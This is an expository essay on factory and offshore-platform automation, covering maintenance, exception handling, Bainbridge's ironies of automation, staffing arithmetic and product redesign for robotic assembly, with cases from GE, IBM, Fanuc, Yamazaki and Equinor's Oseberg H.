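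Cleaning is more varied. Metal chips collect in corners, coolant leaves a film on camera lenses, and dust settles on sensors until they register parts that aren't there. Machine builders can add brushes, air jets and conveyors where they expect dirt.

Calibration means checking a machine against a known reference and correcting it. Machines drift as they warm up and as their parts wear. A machine that has drifted keeps running but makes parts of the wrong size, so a plant can have a long mean time between failures and still produce a lot of scrap. Automatic measurement catches much of this, but the measuring equipment needs calibrating too.

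In a planned overhaul, technicians shut a machine down to replace bearings, belts and seals before they fail. This helps only with parts that wear out. If a part fails at a constant rate, a new one is just as likely to fail as the old one, and the overhaul adds a risk that technicians will fit something wrongly.

Diagnosis is much less predictable. A robot that stops halfway through a movement may have a worn gearbox, a damaged cable or a faulty program, or it may have hit a part that the previous station left crooked. Ayres and Miller listed automatic fault tracing among the capabilities robot makers still sought in 1981. Once a technician knows the cause, the repair sometimes only requires swapping one unit for another.

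Machines already do some maintenance tasks. This makes it hard to defend a claim, reported by Freitas and Merkle, that people will always have to do maintenance and trouble-shooting, however automated a factory becomes. The claim is more plausible for diagnosing faults than for changing a worn tool.

### From operators to technicians

When a company automates a line, the number of operators usually falls much faster than the number of people who look after the machines. In an early example, General Electric spent $16 million on computer-controlled equipment to make motor frames at its locomotive factory in Erie, Pennsylvania. White reports that the work had taken 68 machine operators. In 1983 five workers did it, including one at a computer in a cubicle above the floor. The only person White saw on the floor was adjusting the tools on a large boring machine.

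White also gives the productivity gain as 240 per cent, or 3.4 times as much output per worker. Going from 68 people to five at the same output would mean nearly 14 times as much. GE's calculation may have included maintenance and other support staff, whose numbers had not fallen as much, but White doesn't explain the figure.

A production line can lose more than nine-tenths of its operators while the site as a whole hires people. GE's plan for 1986 was to build a third more locomotives at Erie with 10 per cent more workers, which would have raised output per worker across the complex by about 21 per cent.

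IBM made a similar change at its typewriter plant in Lexington, Kentucky, when it began to automate assembly with robots. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that IBM had spent $10 million on retraining there in 1983 and 1984. The division's manager said IBM was laying off none of the plant's 6,000 employees, though it had encouraged some to transfer to other IBM plants. He didn't say how many operators became technicians, and retraining can also prepare people for other jobs. The retraining is evidence that IBM needed new skills, but it doesn't show how many technicians a robot line needs.

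Freitas and Merkle say that a "few" engineers and technicians worked at IBM's keyboard plant in Texas, but they give no number. The plant ran 168 hours a week and one employee covers about 40, so keeping even one technician there at all times takes just over four people. Keeping three there would have taken about 13, or more to cover holidays and sickness. If the engineers and technicians worked only in the daytime, three would have been enough.

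The description is also second-hand, and it didn't apply to all of IBM's keyboards. A photograph in the Lexington Herald-Leader's *Lexmark keyboard production, 1992* (2017) shows Janet Scott assembling IBM's Model M keyboard in March 1992 at the Lexington plant, which by then belonged to Lexmark, a former IBM division. So IBM's best-known keyboard still involved manual assembly, although IBM had put robots on the typewriter line at the same site years earlier.

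In 1994 Michelin opened a tyre factory in Clermont-Ferrand that, according to Freitas and Merkle, employed only fifty workers and came close to being a lights-out plant. But Michelin kept the factory's capacity secret, so outsiders could not tell whether fifty workers was unusually few for its output.

### Chip plants

Semiconductor plants (fabs) removed direct labour earlier and more thoroughly than most factories. Ayres wrote in 1989 that hands-on work played almost no part in making chips, and that manufacturers had to keep people away from the process to avoid contamination. The main costs were design and equipment.

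eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* (2005) describes how this worked at IBM's fab in East Fishkill, New York. Workers loaded silicon wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made, into closed plastic boxes. Machines then carried the boxes from tool to tool for about a month, while a control program tracked each wafer and told the tools what to make. Between loading and unloading, a person could touch a wafer only if a tool failed. Michael Passow, an IBM engineering manager, put the cost of fully automating a chip plant at $100 million or more. He said it was worth it because people are "where you start making mistakes".

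Although IBM had almost eliminated direct labour at the fab, it was not a lights-out plant. Its clean room was brightly lit, and staff had worked two 12-hour shifts a day, every day of the year, since the plant opened in 2002.

The cost of a stop is probably a large part of the reason. The plant cost between $2 billion and $3 billion. If IBM wrote off $2.5 billion over five years, every hour with the whole plant idle would waste about $57,000. A small machine shop can leave a broken lathe until morning, but at that rate a fab would lose more in one night than several technicians earn in a year. The fab also started 525 wafers a day, so with a month-long process it had roughly 16,000 in progress at any time. A faulty tool could spoil many of them before anybody looked at it.

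Silos on the fab floor held large buffers of boxed wafers between steps, so work could continue elsewhere while technicians repaired one tool. Leaving a tool broken was still expensive, though. More reliable tools would reduce the number of technicians a fab needs on each shift, but its operators will probably want someone there as long as an idle hour is this expensive.

### Offshore platforms

Every visit to an offshore platform needs a boat or a helicopter, so oil companies have a strong reason to count maintenance visits. An unmanned wellhead platform stands over a group of wells and sends the oil or gas through a pipeline to a larger installation, where staff can operate the platform remotely. Ramboll's *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), an engineering consultancy's study for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, divides these platforms into five types.

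| Type | Main equipment | Usual time between visits | Maintenance hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helicopter deck, crane, fire-water system, process equipment | A day to a week | Not given |
| 1 | Helicopter deck, crane | 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 |
| 2 | Crane, no helicopter deck | 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 |
| 3 | No crane or helicopter deck | 6–24 months | Under 500 |
| 4 | One or two wells on a small deck | Half a week to two weeks | Not given |

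If a full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, a type 1 platform needs the work of a little over three people, and a type 3 platform needs less than a third of one person's. Ramboll calls the type 3 figures theoretical, so they are closer to a design target than a measured result. The figures in the table are for older installations with ten wells. New type 2 platforms with few wells needed only 567 to 713 hours a year.

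A type 3 platform that goes six months without a visit runs unattended for about 4,400 hours, six times as long as Fanuc's 720. The comparison favors the platform, because oil flows up a pipe under pressure and doesn't have to be gripped, turned or cut. But design also contributes. Ramboll reports that designers generally leave out spare equipment and buy a small number of very reliable components instead. This lowers N and raises MTBF in the formula for a clean run.

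Unstaffed offshore platforms use materials that hardly corrode, so visiting crews have little to inspect or paint. The crews bring fire extinguishers and life rafts with them, because permanent ones would need regular checks. On the platforms visited least often, crews replace a faulty actuator, the device that opens and closes a valve, instead of repairing it on site. Any repair to the old unit moves to a workshop ashore, where the work is cheaper and safer.

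How often crews visit depends on access and rules as well as on what the equipment needs. Type 4 platforms are the simplest, yet crews go there as often as twice a week because the platforms are usually near the coast and easy to reach by boat. Type 0 platforms can typically operate remotely for one to five weeks, but crews visit at least weekly because helicopters are readily available and some of the older designs are not allowed to run unmanned continuously. Of the reasons given earlier for why work stays human, cost explains many of the visits to type 4 platforms, and rules explain some of those to type 0.

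Equinor's Oseberg H in the North Sea closely resembles type 3. It has no helicopter deck, living quarters or toilet, and staff at the Oseberg field centre operate it remotely. Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018) calls it the first unmanned platform on the Norwegian continental shelf, but Ramboll had counted five there two years earlier, so the claim is true only of platforms as bare as this one. According to Offshore's *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan*, the builders used corrosion-resistant alloys extensively, and Equinor wanted short maintenance campaigns in the best weather.

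Equinor planned one or two maintenance campaigns a year at Oseberg H, and the record for 2025 is consistent with that. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, investigated two accidents there that year, one during a maintenance campaign at the end of May and the other during maintenance work in late October. Crews therefore visited at least twice, but there may have been more visits, since those without an accident may not appear in Havtil's investigations.

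"Once or twice a year" also understates the work. On 30 May, 18 people were on the platform. Working ten-hour days, they would use up Ramboll's 500 hours in less than three days. Another 23 people were on the service vessel, Island Clipper, which was the crew's way onto the platform and their main way off in an emergency. The platform can't be maintained without these 23 people, though they aren't counted as platform staff.

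The maintenance visit in May was meant to prevent downtime, but it stopped production for 21 hours. A hydraulic hose burst on the gangway between the vessel and the platform, and the gangway began to scrape against the railings and throw sparks. The manager at the field centre shut down production as a precaution, and a helicopter evacuated all 18 people. Ramboll gives the uptime of type 2 and type 3 platforms as 95 to 99.5 per cent. At the upper end, a platform is down for 44 hours a year, and the stoppage in May lasted nearly half that long.

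Both accidents can be traced to earlier repairs. In May the vessel's owner had replaced a broken hydraulic joint, found that the original steel pipes didn't fit the new one, and installed hoses as a temporary solution. A coupling on one of them probably had a defect from the steelmaking. In October another hose came loose. A supplier's mechanic had made it overnight in June with a different type of coupling because the right ones were out of stock. The constant-rate formula leaves out such failures, which are more likely soon after somebody has worked on the equipment.

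### Predictive maintenance and repair robots

Predictive maintenance uses measurements such as vibration, temperature or motor current to estimate when a part will fail, so that technicians can replace it first. Its main benefit for lights-out production is moving maintenance from night to day. If monitoring catches four out of five failures on the 50-station line before the night begins, each station's effective MTBF at night rises from 500 to 2,500 hours, and the chance of a night without a failure rises from 45 to 85 per cent.

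The technicians still replace the parts, and may replace more than before, because some warnings are false and some parts would have lasted for months. A warning also has to come early enough for somebody to act on it. A forecast halfway through an unattended month that a bearing will fail tomorrow is useful only if a spare machine can take over. On a platform with two visits a year, forecasts may need to cover the next six months.

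It is unclear how much human work predictive maintenance had replaced by 2026. Ramboll includes condition monitoring and predictive maintenance in its strategy for type 2 platforms but doesn't say how many hours they save. None of the other plants described here has published a before-and-after count of maintenance hours. An advertised cut in downtime wouldn't show how much work had been replaced, because a plant can reduce downtime without employing fewer technicians.

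The accident in May 2025 shows what monitoring would have to do. At about 9 a.m., workers crossing the gangway noticed a faint smell of hydraulic oil. The smell grew stronger around lunchtime, and they reported it. At about 1.25 p.m. the vessel's crew saw drops of oil, but they weren't sure whether the leak was new or the oil was left over from the earlier repair. The hose burst six minutes later, while they were discussing whether to disconnect. The pressure fell to zero in less than five seconds, so a low-pressure alarm would have come too late. An oil-leak sensor might have worked, if somebody had thought to install one there. People noticed the problem more than four hours before the hose burst but didn't diagnose it in time.

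Machines have taken over some maintenance tasks that designers can specify in advance, such as detecting broken tools at Fabco-Air and supplying cutting fluid at Fanuc. Neither company claims that a robot can find and repair an unfamiliar fault, and the Yamazaki technician who spoke of robot repairs in 1981 gave no examples.

Inspection is easier for a robot than repair because inspection doesn't require taking anything apart. After the May accident, the crew of Island Clipper and the field centre agreed to use a drone to look for damage and leaks on Oseberg H. When the gangway failed again in October, three people were on the platform to carry out checks before the maintenance work began.

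## Supervision and the handling of exceptions

Many stops that end an unattended run need no repair. If a screw lies crosswise in a feeder, for example, the machine will run again once somebody removes the screw. The number of people a plant needs to look after its machines depends largely on how often such exceptions occur and how long each one takes to clear.

### The five steps of an exception

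When an exception occurs, a person or a machine has to detect it, diagnose it, recover from it, restart production and prevent it from happening again. For example, a robot may be putting four screws into a metal cover when, after the second one, a screw sticks in the feeder.

A missing screw is easy to detect. A sensor at the feeder's outlet registers that none has arrived for two seconds, and the control program stops the robot. Machines are better than people at detecting anything their designers thought to measure, because they check continuously and react at once, but they are much worse at detecting faults that nobody anticipated. On the gangway to Oseberg H, where there was no leak sensor, people smelled oil hours before a hose burst.

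Diagnosis is harder, and machines often have to call someone at this step. The program registers only that a screw is missing. The hopper may be empty, the outlet blocked or the sensor dirty. Software can check a list of known causes and rule some out, but the real cause may not be on the list. For example, the supplier may have changed the coating on the screws, so that they now stick together.

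Recovery means clearing the jam and deciding what to do with the half-finished cover. A puff of air may free the screw. If it doesn't, somebody has to reach in with tweezers and then either finish the cover by hand or scrap it.

Before a restart, the program's record has to match what is in the machine. If somebody removed the cover to reach the feeder and then put in a new one, the robot may add only two screws to a cover that needs four. The robot may also start moving while a person is within reach. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, reports a Japanese Labour Ministry survey of 190 factories with 4,341 robots. The survey found 300 robot-related disturbances, of which nine injured somebody and two were fatal. It can't have counted every jam, because at one failure per 400 hours, the figure for commercial robots in 1980, that many robots would break down about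 20,000 times in a year of single shifts. Eleven accidents in 300 is therefore probably far above the risk of an ordinary stop, but the accidents are still a reason not to hurry a restart.

Prevention means finding out why the screws stick and changing the screws, the feeder or the supplier. Software can help by counting the stops and showing that most involve one batch. But prevention is the easiest step to skip, because it takes much longer than clearing the jam and the line is already running again. Pierson left a broken machine alone until morning for this reason.

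### Jidoka

Toyota built a production system around the first of these steps. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, who founded the Toyota group, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke. An ordinary loom kept weaving defective cloth until somebody noticed. According to *A Pillar of Toyota Production System*, by the consultancy Strategos, the self-stopping loom let one operator oversee many looms without risking large amounts of bad cloth.

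Toyota calls the principle jidoka, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an abnormality stops and lights up the andon, a display board that shows workers where the problem is, so nobody has to watch the machine while it runs. Vorne, a factory equipment vendor, likewise considers it ideal for the machine to detect the problem and stop, and for people to do the rest.

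Jidoka also applies where people do the work. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* distinguishes mechanical jidoka from human jidoka, in which workers stop the line themselves when they notice anything suspicious. In an interview with the Lean Enterprise Institute, a Mr Harada said that the team leader on a Toyota assembly line then hurries over, makes a quick diagnosis, and either repairs the part within one work cycle or tags it for repair elsewhere. The team leader looks for the cause afterwards, so production can resume before anybody fully understands the fault.

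Jidoka makes unattended running safer without extending it. The automatic stops at Florence prevented a night of bad castings but left the machine idle until morning.

Toyota's method also limits how quickly a company can automate. Its engineers are supposed to do a job thoroughly by hand, improve it and learn what can go wrong before building a machine that detects those abnormalities. Toyota maintains that machines can't improve on their own and that only humans can improve them, though this is company philosophy, not an experimental result. Some of the detection work has already moved from people to machines. Strategos notes that automatic equipment in the 1950s to 1970s often still needed a person to detect abnormalities, whereas modern machines have sensors for broken tools, jams and defects.

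### How many machines one person can tend

A machine that stops twice in an eight-hour shift, for six minutes each time, takes 12 of the shift's 480 minutes, or 2.5 per cent of a person. Someone who spends 80 per cent of the shift on stops can tend 32 such machines:

machines per person = (share of time spent on stops × shift length) / (stops per machine × minutes per stop)

Suppose the company now automates some of the recovery, so that each machine needs a person only once a shift, but for 24 minutes. Each machine then takes 5 per cent of an employee's time, and the same employee can tend only 16. Although the machines stop half as often, the company needs twice as many people to tend them.

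The table adds two cases in between. The last column gives the average time a machine waits before the person gets to it, calculated with a standard queueing model in which stops come at random and vary widely in length.

| Stops per shift | Minutes per stop | Share of a person per machine | Machines per person | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5% | 32 | 14 minutes |
| 1 | 6 | 1.25% | 64 | 17 minutes |
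| 1 | 12 | 2.5% | 32 | 27 minutes |
| 1 | 24 | 5% | 16 | 42 minutes |

Halving the stops lets one person tend more machines as long as the remaining stops average less than 12 minutes. At 12 minutes automation saves no labour, and above 12 it requires more labour.

Removing a stop always removes some work, so the bad case, in which one person can tend fewer machines, arises only if the remaining stops take longer than the same stops did before. Automating the easy stops and leaving the hard ones is not enough to cause it. Suppose the two stops originally took two minutes and ten minutes. If the company automates the two-minute stop, the average stop rises from six minutes to ten, yet one person can now tend 38 machines instead of 32. If it automates the ten-minute stop instead, one person can tend 192.

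Automatic recovery can make the remaining faults harder for people to fix. The equipment that clears easy jams can itself break down in new ways. A machine that has tried three automatic recoveries before alerting someone may be in a more unusual state than one that stopped at once. The person who responds may also be out of practice.

The calculation leaves out walking time. If it takes two minutes to reach each machine, one person can look after 24 machines, not 32. The calculation also assumes that this person can deal with every stop and has no other urgent work. Keeping someone busy for 80 per cent of the shift makes sense only if idle machines cost little. With 20 machines instead of 32, the person would be busy about half the time, and a stopped machine would wait an average of five minutes instead of 14. The extra staff time is worth paying for in a chip plant, where idle machines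 are expensive, but may not be in a shop with old lathes.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that automation makes the remaining work harder comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In these systems a computer controls the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

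Bainbridge argued that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the job as possible, but they still leave behind "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator's job is therefore an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to how anybody could do it well. Bainbridge also called designers' errors a potentially major source of operating problems. She had no figures because people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them, as they were difficult to interpret.

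Automation can leave people with badly designed tasks. The National Academies' *The Human Role in Advanced Manufacturing Systems* describes an injection-moulding control system in which added colour graphics and keyboards made a relatively easy job quite difficult for the operators. The same chapter mentions process and power plants where the automation could fail in so many ways that it confused the people it was supposed to help.

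One of the tasks left to people is monitoring. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If so, Fanuc's night employee could not have watched the cameras effectively for a whole shift. An alarm solves most of this problem, and jidoka is essentially a system of alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

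An automatic controller can hide a small fault from even an attentive operator. If it compensates for a slow leak, for example, the readings stay normal until it can't compensate any more. And if the company installed a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

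Bainbridge's other main argument was that skills fade without practice. She pointed to studies in which operators moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output went smoothly to the target, whereas with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Since physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. This is an inference, because the studies compared different people and did not measure how quickly an expert loses skill.

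Diagnosis suffers in the same way, because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

The number of machines affects how much practice people get. Suppose each machine develops a certain fault once in ten years. In a three-shift plant, someone who tends 32 machines during one shift sees the fault about once a year. If the machines can clear it automatically nine times out of ten, that person sees it about once in ten years, and only in cases the machine couldn't solve.

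Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who answers an alarm has not had this preparation. If the plant can stay stopped meanwhile, they first have to find out what happened, which can lengthen a stop from the ten minutes it used to take to 24.

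### Training, displays and removing the operator

Bainbridge considered having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't practical, train on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process basically behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general problem-solving. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Staffing calculations should include that expense, which isn't counted in the minutes per stop.

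Better displays can show operators what the readings should be as well as what they are. But if a computer can work out the correct values, it can also compare them with the readings and raise the alarm, so the display gives little reason for a person to watch. Bainbridge speculated, based on research on memory, that people who rely on a very good display may also learn less about the underlying process.

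Experiments on computer assistance gave mixed results. In one that Bainbridge cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Assistance seems to help most when people are overloaded, unlike operators watching a screen on a quiet night.

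The most radical reply is to remove the operator entirely, which Bainbridge accepted in some cases. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, no person can respond in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable, and if it can't be, nobody should build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. She still expected people to remain involved in automated systems, partly for reasons of cost, because some automation would cost more than the product justified, and partly for reasons of choice, because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without a human component.

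Her argument therefore applies less strongly to a machine shop than to a refinery or an aircraft. A lathe can stop safely and stay off until morning, so nobody has to take over under time pressure. Automatic shutdown deals with the danger and most of the vigilance problem, but somebody still has to diagnose the stoppage the next day.

Three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that rely heavily on technology to identify where the ironies persisted.

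### What people did in computer-integrated plants

In the 1980s engineers began to link design, planning and machine control through computers, which they called computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM). Karl-H. Ebel of the International Labour Organization wrote about staffing these plants in *Manning the unmanned factory* (1989). He returned to the subject at a conference in July 1990 (proceedings in Haywood, 1990, *CIM*).

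Ebel told the conference that work was shifting gradually from direct to indirect labour and that unskilled manual jobs were disappearing. He saw no sign of the enormous job losses that some models predicted. One reason was that only about 5 to 7 per cent of workers in highly industrialised countries used this kind of equipment, according to studies he cited. He also thought that a shortage of skilled workers was driving companies to automate. That shortage would remain a problem if the new plants needed skilled people to handle exceptions.

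The ILO Encyclopaedia lists the remaining jobs as programming the machines, monitoring production, maintaining the equipment and various support tasks. Operators mainly monitored production, solved problems and made decisions. Reviews of these workplaces found that automation could remove heavy and dangerous work, but the new jobs could be stressful because of constant monitoring, little contact with colleagues and equipment that behaved unpredictably. Some programmers and maintenance workers enjoyed the challenge, though pressure from managers to finish quickly often spoiled it.

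Observers disagreed about whether such jobs needed more skill or less. Ebel warned of deskilling. The National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". But in *Failure, Uncertainty and Control* (1985), Buchanan and Bessant found that the operators of a computer-controlled pigment plant in Scotland needed considerable skill. Their evidence was unusually direct, coming from a two-year participant observation study, followed three years later by interviews and observation of one full shift. However, the study covered only one plant, and making pigment is a continuous process, unlike making parts.

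These findings are compatible if the skill is needed only occasionally. An operator may do almost nothing for most of a shift and then have to solve a problem that the control system couldn't. An employer who judges the job by an average hour will underpay and undertrain operators. Ebel similarly said that companies couldn't give people more responsibility without training them for it.

Some operators also resisted being limited to monitoring. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. Ebel warned employers not to underestimate how ingeniously workers could evade computerised control and monitoring. Such behaviour may help operators keep their skills, but it also makes it hard to tell from a control system's specification how a plant actually runs.

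Haywood's study of companies with flexible manufacturing systems in Sweden and Britain describes an exception that no machine on the floor could have resolved. Operators at a Swedish company had trouble machining some forgings, perhaps because of the material. They bypassed the managers of both companies and telephoned the worker responsible at the supplier's foundry. Replacements were available within hours, when the formal procedure would have taken days. Solving the problem depended less on technical skill than on knowing whom to call and having permission to do it.

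Another Swedish company, which claimed the country's widest experience with such systems, told Haywood that it didn't particularly want to run them unmanned. It expected an unmanned system to cost much more and thought quality might suffer. For these reasons it kept people there, although it already knew how to use the technology.

The National Research Council's *The Competitive Edge* (1991) predicted that operators in integrated plants would have to analyse problems and implement solutions, often by programming, and that one operator would also take over machine set-up and quality monitoring, which had been separate jobs. A person with all these duties can't spend 80 per cent of a shift on machine stops, so each operator in the staffing calculation would cover fewer machines.

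### Supervising machines from a distance

A supervisor doesn't have to be in the same building as the machines. Staff at the Oseberg field centre operate a platform remotely, and Fabco-Air's employees can see machine data on their phones at home. A remote supervisor with cameras and control software can diagnose many exceptions and restart the machine, but can't remove a stuck screw without a robot on site that can do it.

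The main saving comes from sharing people between sites. Suppose three small factories have ten machines each, and every machine stops twice a shift for six minutes. One person at each factory would be busy for a quarter of the shift. A remote supervisor who could deal with all 60 stops would be busy for three quarters of it, and the factories would need one supervisor instead of three.

However, if one stop in ten has to be fixed in person, each factory has two such stops a shift. It can leave those machines idle until morning, as Mazak did at Florence, or keep someone nearby to fix them. If each factory keeps someone there anyway, the remote supervisor is an additional employee. The saving therefore depends much more on the few stops that must be fixed in person than on how many machines the supervisor can monitor.

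Remote supervision could also reduce the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge. A fault that each machine has once in ten years would occur about 320 times a year among 3,200 machines. A specialist who took every call about it on one of three shifts would handle about two a week. The specialist would become good at recognising the fault from data, but the people on site would get even less practice at diagnosing it.

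Xiaomi doesn't publish how many machines each person in the war room at its Changping plant supervises. That number would mean little without data on how often the machines stop and for how long. In the staffing table, one person tends 64 machines in one row and 16 in another, and is equally busy in both. A useful figure for remote supervision would also include the people who go to the machine when the supervisor can't fix the problem from the screen.

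## Redesigning products and changing over production lines

An automatic line can make only what engineers have prepared it to make. They prepare it before the first run and again whenever the product changes, so a plant with nobody on the floor at night may still need a large engineering office during the day. The size of that office depends mainly on how often the plant has to make something new.

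### What engineers do before a run

Suppose a factory wants a robot cell to machine a new pump housing. Once the designers have settled its shape, engineers choose the cutting tools and design a fixture that clamps each raw casting in the same position. A programmer then writes the machine's movements. In the trial run, a drill may hit a clamp, metal chips may block a hole, or the robot may fail to let go of an oily part. Engineers correct these faults before they leave the cell to run alone.

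Writing the programs alone can take a lot of work. In a 1988 keynote that Ranta (1989) included in *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing*, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School described how the Italian gunmaker Beretta adopted computer-controlled machine tools. One gun barrel needed 6,300 lines of code. The machine could move a tool through space but couldn't see, so the programmer had to write a response for every condition that might vary, such as a casting slightly larger than the last one. Jaikumar estimated that these machines needed at least ten times as much detail in their instructions as the older ones, in which cams and jigs guided the tool.

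Much of the necessary knowledge was in the machinists' heads. Early programs often worked badly because the programmers didn't fully understand how tools wore or how pieces of metal differed. Experienced operators allowed for both without writing anything down. Jaikumar thought more of this knowledge would eventually become explicit.

A flexible manufacturing system also needs software to coordinate its machines and transport. The American supplier Kearney and Trecker estimated that its then-current generation of software had taken about 130 person-years to develop, according to *Flexible Manufacturing Systems* (Bessant, 1985), an overview for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. The supplier could spread that work over many customers, but an installation often needed custom software as well.

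Some of the benefits of automation come from this preparation rather than the machines. Bessant cites Dempsey's review of around 39 flexible systems. On average, companies could achieve 40 per cent of the predicted benefits before the equipment arrived, often within six months, because planning exposed wasteful habits that they could correct without major investment. Dempsey also described a 1968 installation that achieved many of the same benefits with conventional machines. Anyone who compares a plant before and after automation is therefore likely to credit the robots with savings that people made by rethinking the work.

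### Fanuc's motor controller

Engineers can often redesign a product to make it easier for robots to assemble, a practice called design for automatic assembly. A robot can insert a part more easily from above than sideways with a turn, and a part that snaps into place needs no screw. Removing a part altogether is even better. If a part doesn't have to move relative to its neighbours, be made of a different material or come off for repairs, engineers can usually merge it with the part next to it.

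Fanuc displayed the German slogan "Weniger Teile" (fewer parts) at its plants. In 1987 its chief executive, Inaba, told Fortune that his engineers had reduced the number of parts in a motor controller, the device that regulates a motor's speed, from 1,070 to 573 and eliminated all the cables and metal stamping. Robots now assembled the controller in six minutes, compared with 90 before.

The number of parts fell by 46 per cent and the assembly time by 93 per cent. At the old pace of about five seconds a part, assembling 573 parts would have taken 48 minutes. On this rough estimate, having fewer parts saved 42 of the 84 minutes, and the robots and the rest of the redesign, including the removal of the cables, saved the other 42.

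The saving can't be divided neatly between the engineers and the robots, because robots handle cables badly and might not have been able to assemble the controller at all without the redesign. The engineers avoided the problem by designing a controller without cables. Tesla later simplified parts of its Model 3 for a similar reason.

Inaba's figures also leave some doubt about what Fanuc measured. Six minutes for 573 parts is about 0.6 seconds a part, which is too fast for one robot arm handling parts one at a time. Several robots may have worked at once, or the total may include small electronic components that special machines place very quickly. The six minutes could also be the time between finished controllers, in which case each controller spent longer on the line.

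The American Prospect's *New Industrial Culture Journeys Toward Collaboration* (1991) reports that new checkout registers from the American manufacturer NCR had 85 per cent fewer parts than the previous model and took a quarter of the time to assemble. NCR had brought designers, production engineers and factory workers into closer contact in an experiment that began at its Atlanta plant in early 1987. Designers may not know which parts are awkward to fit until they talk to the workers who assemble the product every day.

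NCR's assembly time fell by a smaller percentage than its number of parts, so the average part took about 1.7 times as long to fit as before. This may be because screws and clips, which are quick to fit, are the easiest parts for engineers to remove. If the same was true at Fanuc, having fewer parts saved less than 42 minutes, and the robots and the removal of the cables saved more.

### How long a changeover takes

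Changeover is the work of switching a line from one product or version to another. On older automatic lines it could take months. In *Manufacturing Automation in Japan*, a report on factory visits in 1986, Kemelhor recalls helping to automate a Ford engine plant in the 1950s. The plant made 3,000 V8 engines a day, and thousands of relays and solenoids controlled its machinery. Retooling it for a different type of engine would have taken three to six months.

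Computer-controlled machine tools made many changeovers much faster. Jaikumar wrote that Beretta could switch products just by switching programs. But this works only if the new part suits the same kind of machine, it fits the fixture, and the necessary tools are already in the magazine.

Bessant distinguishes short-term flexibility, the ability to switch quickly between products a plant already makes, from long-term flexibility, the ability to take on entirely new ones. Short-term flexibility is much easier to automate because engineers have already designed the fixtures and tested the programs.

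A British maker of motor components spent about £4.5 million on an automatic line of nine machines for crankcases. The market then shrank and left the line with far too little to do, so the company looked at using it for other components, including some in aluminium instead of cast iron. Although the line worked well, converting it would take a year and cost around £500,000 more, largely for new tooling. Bessant considers this a success for flexible automation, since going back to separate conventional machines would have cost more.

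A short changeover can still require a lot of human work. At Yamazaki's plant in Oguchi, which ran a night shift with nobody present, four operators loaded castings onto pallets by hand. They could prepare one pallet while the machines worked on others, so a machine had to stop only to exchange pallets, but people still had to clamp every casting. A company that advertises a two-minute changeover may be counting only the time the machine is idle.

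### Flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and Japan

Jaikumar's *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986) compares flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and Japan. He found that Japanese companies made many more kinds of part on each system, kept their machines busier and were more likely to run them untended. American companies tended to use similar equipment to make large quantities of a few parts. Jaikumar blamed management more than technology. In Japan, small teams of engineers stayed with a system after installing it and kept improving its programs, whereas American companies often moved the engineers to other projects once the system worked.

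Bessant also reported that Japanese companies put far more kinds of part through their systems than American companies did, but he explained it somewhat differently. He wrote that American systems were expensive and technically very sophisticated, having mostly grown out of defence and aerospace work at large companies, while Japan had aimed for simpler technology that suited more kinds of company. If he is right, the two countries bought systems for different purposes, and how well they managed them does not fully explain the difference in variety.

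Untended running was common in Japan but far from universal. In a survey that Bessant cites, 14 of 29 Japanese systems for box-shaped parts, such as gearbox housings, ran an unmanned night shift, but only one of nine systems for round parts, such as axles, did. The total was 15 of 38, or 39 per cent. Even this may be too high, because Bessant warns that "unmanned" usually meant a plant could run without people for short periods if necessary.

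The Oguchi plant shows how much engineering such a system needed. It made 74 kinds of part and about 1,400 pieces a month, an average of 19 of each. Yamazaki had designed its products so that many could share the same cutting tools, and one of the two lines made 51 kinds of part with only 44 tools. The plant's machines were in use about 95 per cent of the time in 1983, partly because Yamazaki ran them below the best cutting speed so that tools would last longer. Utilisation is therefore a poor measure of output, because a plant can raise it by working more slowly.

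Oguchi also had many more workers than the twelve Yamazaki advertised. According to Bessant, a researcher named Driscoll found that perhaps ten times as many people, or about 60, supported the six direct operators. They wrote programs, removed metal chips, and loaded and unloaded parts. Those who loaded parts were doing direct labour.

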